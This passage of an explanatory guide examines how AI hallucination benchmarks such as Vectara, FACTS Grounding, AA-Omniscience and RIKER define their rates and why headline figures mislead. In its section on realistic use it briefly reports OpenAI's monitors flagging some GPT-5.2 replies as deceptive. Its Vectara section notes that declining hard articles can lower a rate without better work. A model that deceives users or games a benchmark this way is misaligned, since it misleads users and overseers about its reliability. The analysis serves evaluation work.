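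The last two figures are 100% minus the published scores. Any of the three could appear in a headline as the model's error rate, but the last also counts replies that claim nothing false. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers the Vectara and Artificial Analysis tests under the same heading, "Factuality and Truthfulness", although Vectara's test measures faithfulness to an article and Artificial Analysis's measures recall.

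### Unsupported claims in summaries

Vectara gives a model one article at a time and asks for a short summary that uses only the information in the article, with no inferences. Its own classifier, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is therefore the percentage of summaries that fail, not the percentage of false claims.

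The rate leaves out articles that the model declined to summarise. Suppose two models would each go wrong on 100 of the same 1,000 articles. The first summarises all 1,000, so its rate is 10%. The second declines the 200 hardest, including 60 of the 100 it would have got wrong. That leaves 40 faulty summaries out of 800, a rate of 5%, although the second model is no better at summarising than the first. Vectara publishes each model's answer rate for this reason, and its list of the top 25 models at launch included only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

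Vectara scores also depend on their date, because the company replaced its test set in late 2025. The previous *Hallucination Leaderboard* used short documents, and the best models had bunched together at the top. The new set has over 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex, such as a page from a technical manual. Rates on the new set are much higher, so a model that went from 2% on the old set to 8% on the new one hasn't necessarily become worse.

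When the new set came out, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate of the models Vectara named, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The more capable models may have done worse because they draw more inferences from an article, which the instructions forbid even when the inference is correct, but Vectara didn't test this. Vectara also didn't compare HHEM's ratings on the new articles with human ratings in its launch post, so some of the difference could come from the classifier.

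Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with length. Someone summarising short news stories should therefore expect a lower error rate than the overall figure, and someone summarising manuals should expect a higher one. These launch scores are also about a year old and include none of the models that led AA-Omniscience in autumn 2026.

### Long answers based on a document

FACTS Grounding deals with refusals differently. In the original version (Google DeepMind, 2024), each of the 1,719 examples has a system instruction, a document and a user's request. Judge models first decide whether the answer properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it fails, even if everything in it is true. If it does, the judges then check whether the document supports it. A model therefore can't raise its score by declining difficult requests or by replying with one safe sentence.

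The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the score was the average of their verdicts. Using models from three companies should limit the effect of any judge's preference for its own answers. The 2025 version uses newer judges and is part of a larger suite that also tests recall, web search and questions about images. The table shows some of the December 2025 scores, in per cent.

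| Model | Grounding | Recall | Search | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 53.6 |

The overall score is the average of the four parts, so it can hide a weakness in one of them. Gemini 3 Pro came first overall because of its high scores on recall and search, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about five points higher on grounding, which measures how well a model keeps to a document. The grounding scores have margins of error of about two points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap. OpenAI's o3 scored 52.0 overall but only 36.2 on grounding. For a firm that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its contracts, the grounding score is a better guide than the overall ranking.

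The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported on 25 March 2026 that GPT-5.2 led with a grounding score of 76.17%. That is two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's December score, a difference within the margin of error. Even this score predates the models of autumn 2026. The other 24% of GPT-5.2's answers did not necessarily all contain hallucinations, since some may have failed for missing the request.

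### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

The original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health, business and software engineering. A language model wrote them from academic and industry sources. The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread, because it leaves out every question that the model answered correctly:

$$h = \frac{W}{W + P + N}$$

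Here $W$ is the number of wrong answers, $P$ the number of partly correct ones and $N$ the number of questions the model didn't attempt. The rate measures what a model does when it fails to give the correct answer.

In April 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of answers correct at its highest reasoning setting. Secondary reports add a hallucination rate of 86%, but Artificial Analysis' summary doesn't confirm this because it lists only the models with the lowest rates. If both figures are right, GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly, and 86% of those 43, or about 37, were wrong answers. For simplicity, we can assume it left the other six blank.

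| What a reader might want to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of all the questions did it get wrong? | 37 of 100 | 37% |
| How many of the answers it gave were wrong? | 37 of 94 | 39% |
| When it didn't have the correct answer, how often did it give a wrong one? | 37 of 43 | 86% |

All three percentages describe the same 100 replies. Someone who reads that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 86% of the time" will probably think 86 of those replies were false, more than twice the real number.

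A model with a lower hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers. For example, a model that answers only 20% of questions correctly and has a 50% hallucination rate gives wrong answers to 40% of all questions, slightly more than GPT-5.5. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If GPT-5.5 correctly answered three of the six questions it had left blank, it would still give 37 wrong answers, but out of 40 questions not answered correctly instead of 43, so its rate would rise to about 93%.

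### The leaders in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. By 1 November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Its maximum is 100, and zero means that a model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones.

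If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, the published figures for two of these models are enough to calculate the rest. The published figures are a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and a net score of 46 and the accuracy shown in the table for Claude Fable 5.1. The table's other figures are calculated and rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
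|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Out of every hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 answers about nine more correctly than Carbon, and about 17 more incorrectly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If answers are marked like an exam, with one point for each correct answer, Fable scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and Carbon does when it is more.

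Gemini 4 Argon's 4% also partly reflects how many questions it didn't fully answer. It wasn't in the top three for net score, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly, and it must have given a partial answer or none to roughly half or more. That may suit a pharmacist, though Fable would be a better choice for a quiz team.

These results are a big improvement on those from the test's launch in November 2025, when frontier models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Comparing accuracy over time is riskier, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The hallucination rate should be less affected, because any dropped questions that a model had answered correctly never counted towards its rate. The lowest rate in April was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20, so the fall to 4% probably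 reflects a real difference between the models.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions, so a model could have seen those in training. The company compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points, which is good evidence that memorised questions aren't inflating the results.

The test has a narrower use than its name suggests. Artificial Analysis describes the questions as difficult, so a model will do better on the facts people usually ask about. The results are also for particular settings, such as "max" or "high", which control how much a model reasons. A free chatbot may use a weaker setting or a different model. A chatbot that searches the web could find many answers it can't recall, but it could misreport what it finds.

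### Questions that the documents can't answer

The largest of these studies covers a different case, where a user asks about something the supplied documents don't contain. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weights models on his RIKER benchmark, which generates documents from a database of invented people and leases. He gave the models about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of documents, at four temperature settings, and ran each combination eight times. The study used 172 billion tokens, over 99% of them input.

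The main result is the *fabrication rate*, the share of these unanswerable questions for which a model made up an answer. The table uses each model's best temperature.

| Length of documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 0 |

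With the shortest documents, the better models typically invented 5% to 7% of these answers, and the median model about a quarter. As in Roig's earlier tests, being good at finding facts didn't mean a model was good at not inventing them. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found about the same share of facts that were in a document (91% and 90%), but when the fact wasn't there, GLM made one up 3.4% of the time and Llama 49.5%.

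Roig concludes that a model's family matters more than its size, and that resistance to fabrication probably comes from training. The GLM models support this. The Llama 3.1 results are less clear, with rates of 40% for the smallest model, 49.5% for the middle one and 26.5% for the largest. Roig calls the smallest and largest models' rates similar, but a gap of about 13 points is not small. He also didn't train any models, so the study can't show which part of the training made the difference.

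These rates apply only to unanswerable questions. If one question in twenty has no answer in a company's documents, a model with a fabrication rate of 25% will invent answers to 1.25% of all questions. If half the questions have no answer, the figure is 12.5%. To get the total error rate, the company would also have to add the model's mistakes on questions that the documents do answer.

### Does length or temperature matter?

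Roig's table covers only eleven models at 200,000 tokens, and the five with the lowest fabrication rates on short documents aren't among them, so its last row doesn't show that no model can be trusted at that length. It is better to compare each model with itself at different lengths. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of 26 models and fell for seven, with a median change of about four points. Between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, it rose for nine of eleven, in some cases by a large amount. GLM 4.6 went from 14% to 70%. Longer documents usually make fabrication worse, but the size of the effect varies so much that a developer has to test the chosen model at the length it will handle.

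*Temperature* controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero it never does, and developers often use zero in the hope of getting more factual answers. Roig disputes this practice. He compared 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and found that in 53% of them a temperature above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the four settings he tested were above zero. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would win about 75% of the time by chance. Zero won 47% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, which if anything favours zero. The differences were also mostly small. On the shortest documents, a model's overall accuracy typically varied by about two points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by over 70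 points.

Roig's case against temperature zero is stronger for a different failure, in which some models given long documents repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of replies at temperature zero and 2% at the highest setting. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so it can't easily break out of a loop.

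Changing the kind of hardware usually changed accuracy by less than one point. All the documents were in English. The tests took place around the end of 2025 and didn't include any closed commercial models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Rates in realistic use

Tests like these use difficult questions or look for one kind of failure, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user will get a bad answer. Developers can best measure this because they can examine real chats. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its own monitors had flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses in real chats as deceptive. The true rate of factual errors could be much higher, because the 1.6% is a share of all responses, including many with little risk of an invented fact, and the monitors can miss errors that leave no trace in the model's reasoning.

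Outside testers get very different results. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants across several languages and regions and found that they misrepresented news content in 45% of cases, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. An answer can misrepresent a story by leaving out important context or presenting an opinion as fact, so the 45% figure isn't a rate of invented details. News is also hard for chatbots because the facts may have changed since their training.

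The 45% and 1.6% rates are compatible because they measure different things. Testers found a problem in 45% of answers about news, while an automated monitor flagged 1.6% of replies on all subjects as deceptive. Converting one rate into the other would require knowing how many chats concern news and how many faults the monitor missed.

Voronoi sets the broadcasters' result beside accuracy and hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis, and describes those rates as what users encounter in real-world deployments. That description is wrong if the rates come from AA-Omniscience, which asks obscure questions, including legal ones. A rate based on such questions won't predict how often a chatbot makes an error when a lawyer asks it to tidy up an email.

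Some newer tests are closer to real work. Artificial Analysis also runs a version of a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. The test checks each finished document against the source material, and work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This suits law firms, which can't send a client a contract with an invented clause, even if the rest is excellent. But models can also fail tasks for other reasons, so the score can't serve as a hallucination rate either.

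A business can estimate its own rate by having a person check a random sample of its chatbot's answers. If 30 of 300 contain an unsupported detail, the estimated rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. If none do, the true rate is probably below 1%. The result will apply only to that model and those kinds of request, but those are the ones the business uses.

### Failures outside all of these rates

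None of the tests in this section would have caught the invented detail in the thank-you note to Tom. The chatbot added "Saturday" though nobody had asked which day Tom worked. AA-Omniscience and RIKER test whether a model gives a false answer when asked for a fact. Vectara's test does catch details that a model adds unasked, but only in summaries, which can be checked against the original article. A letter can be checked only against what the user has typed.

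The "Column D" error is even further from what these tests measure, because their prompts don't include a finished, unrelated task before the request. Vectara gives the model a single article with instructions, and FACTS Grounding gives it a document and a request. A model could therefore rank first on both and still mention a spreadsheet from an earlier task in a thank-you note.

None of these sources gives a rate of carryover between tasks in everyday chats for the models of autumn 2026. The closest figure is the 14% rate of context pollution in GPT-5.2's replies, but that rate isn't limited to carryover between tasks, and GPT-5.2 is no longer current. The newer models' improvement on AA-Omniscience can't be used to estimate the missing rate, because a model can learn to say "I don't know" to a hard question without getting better at recognising that an earlier task is finished.
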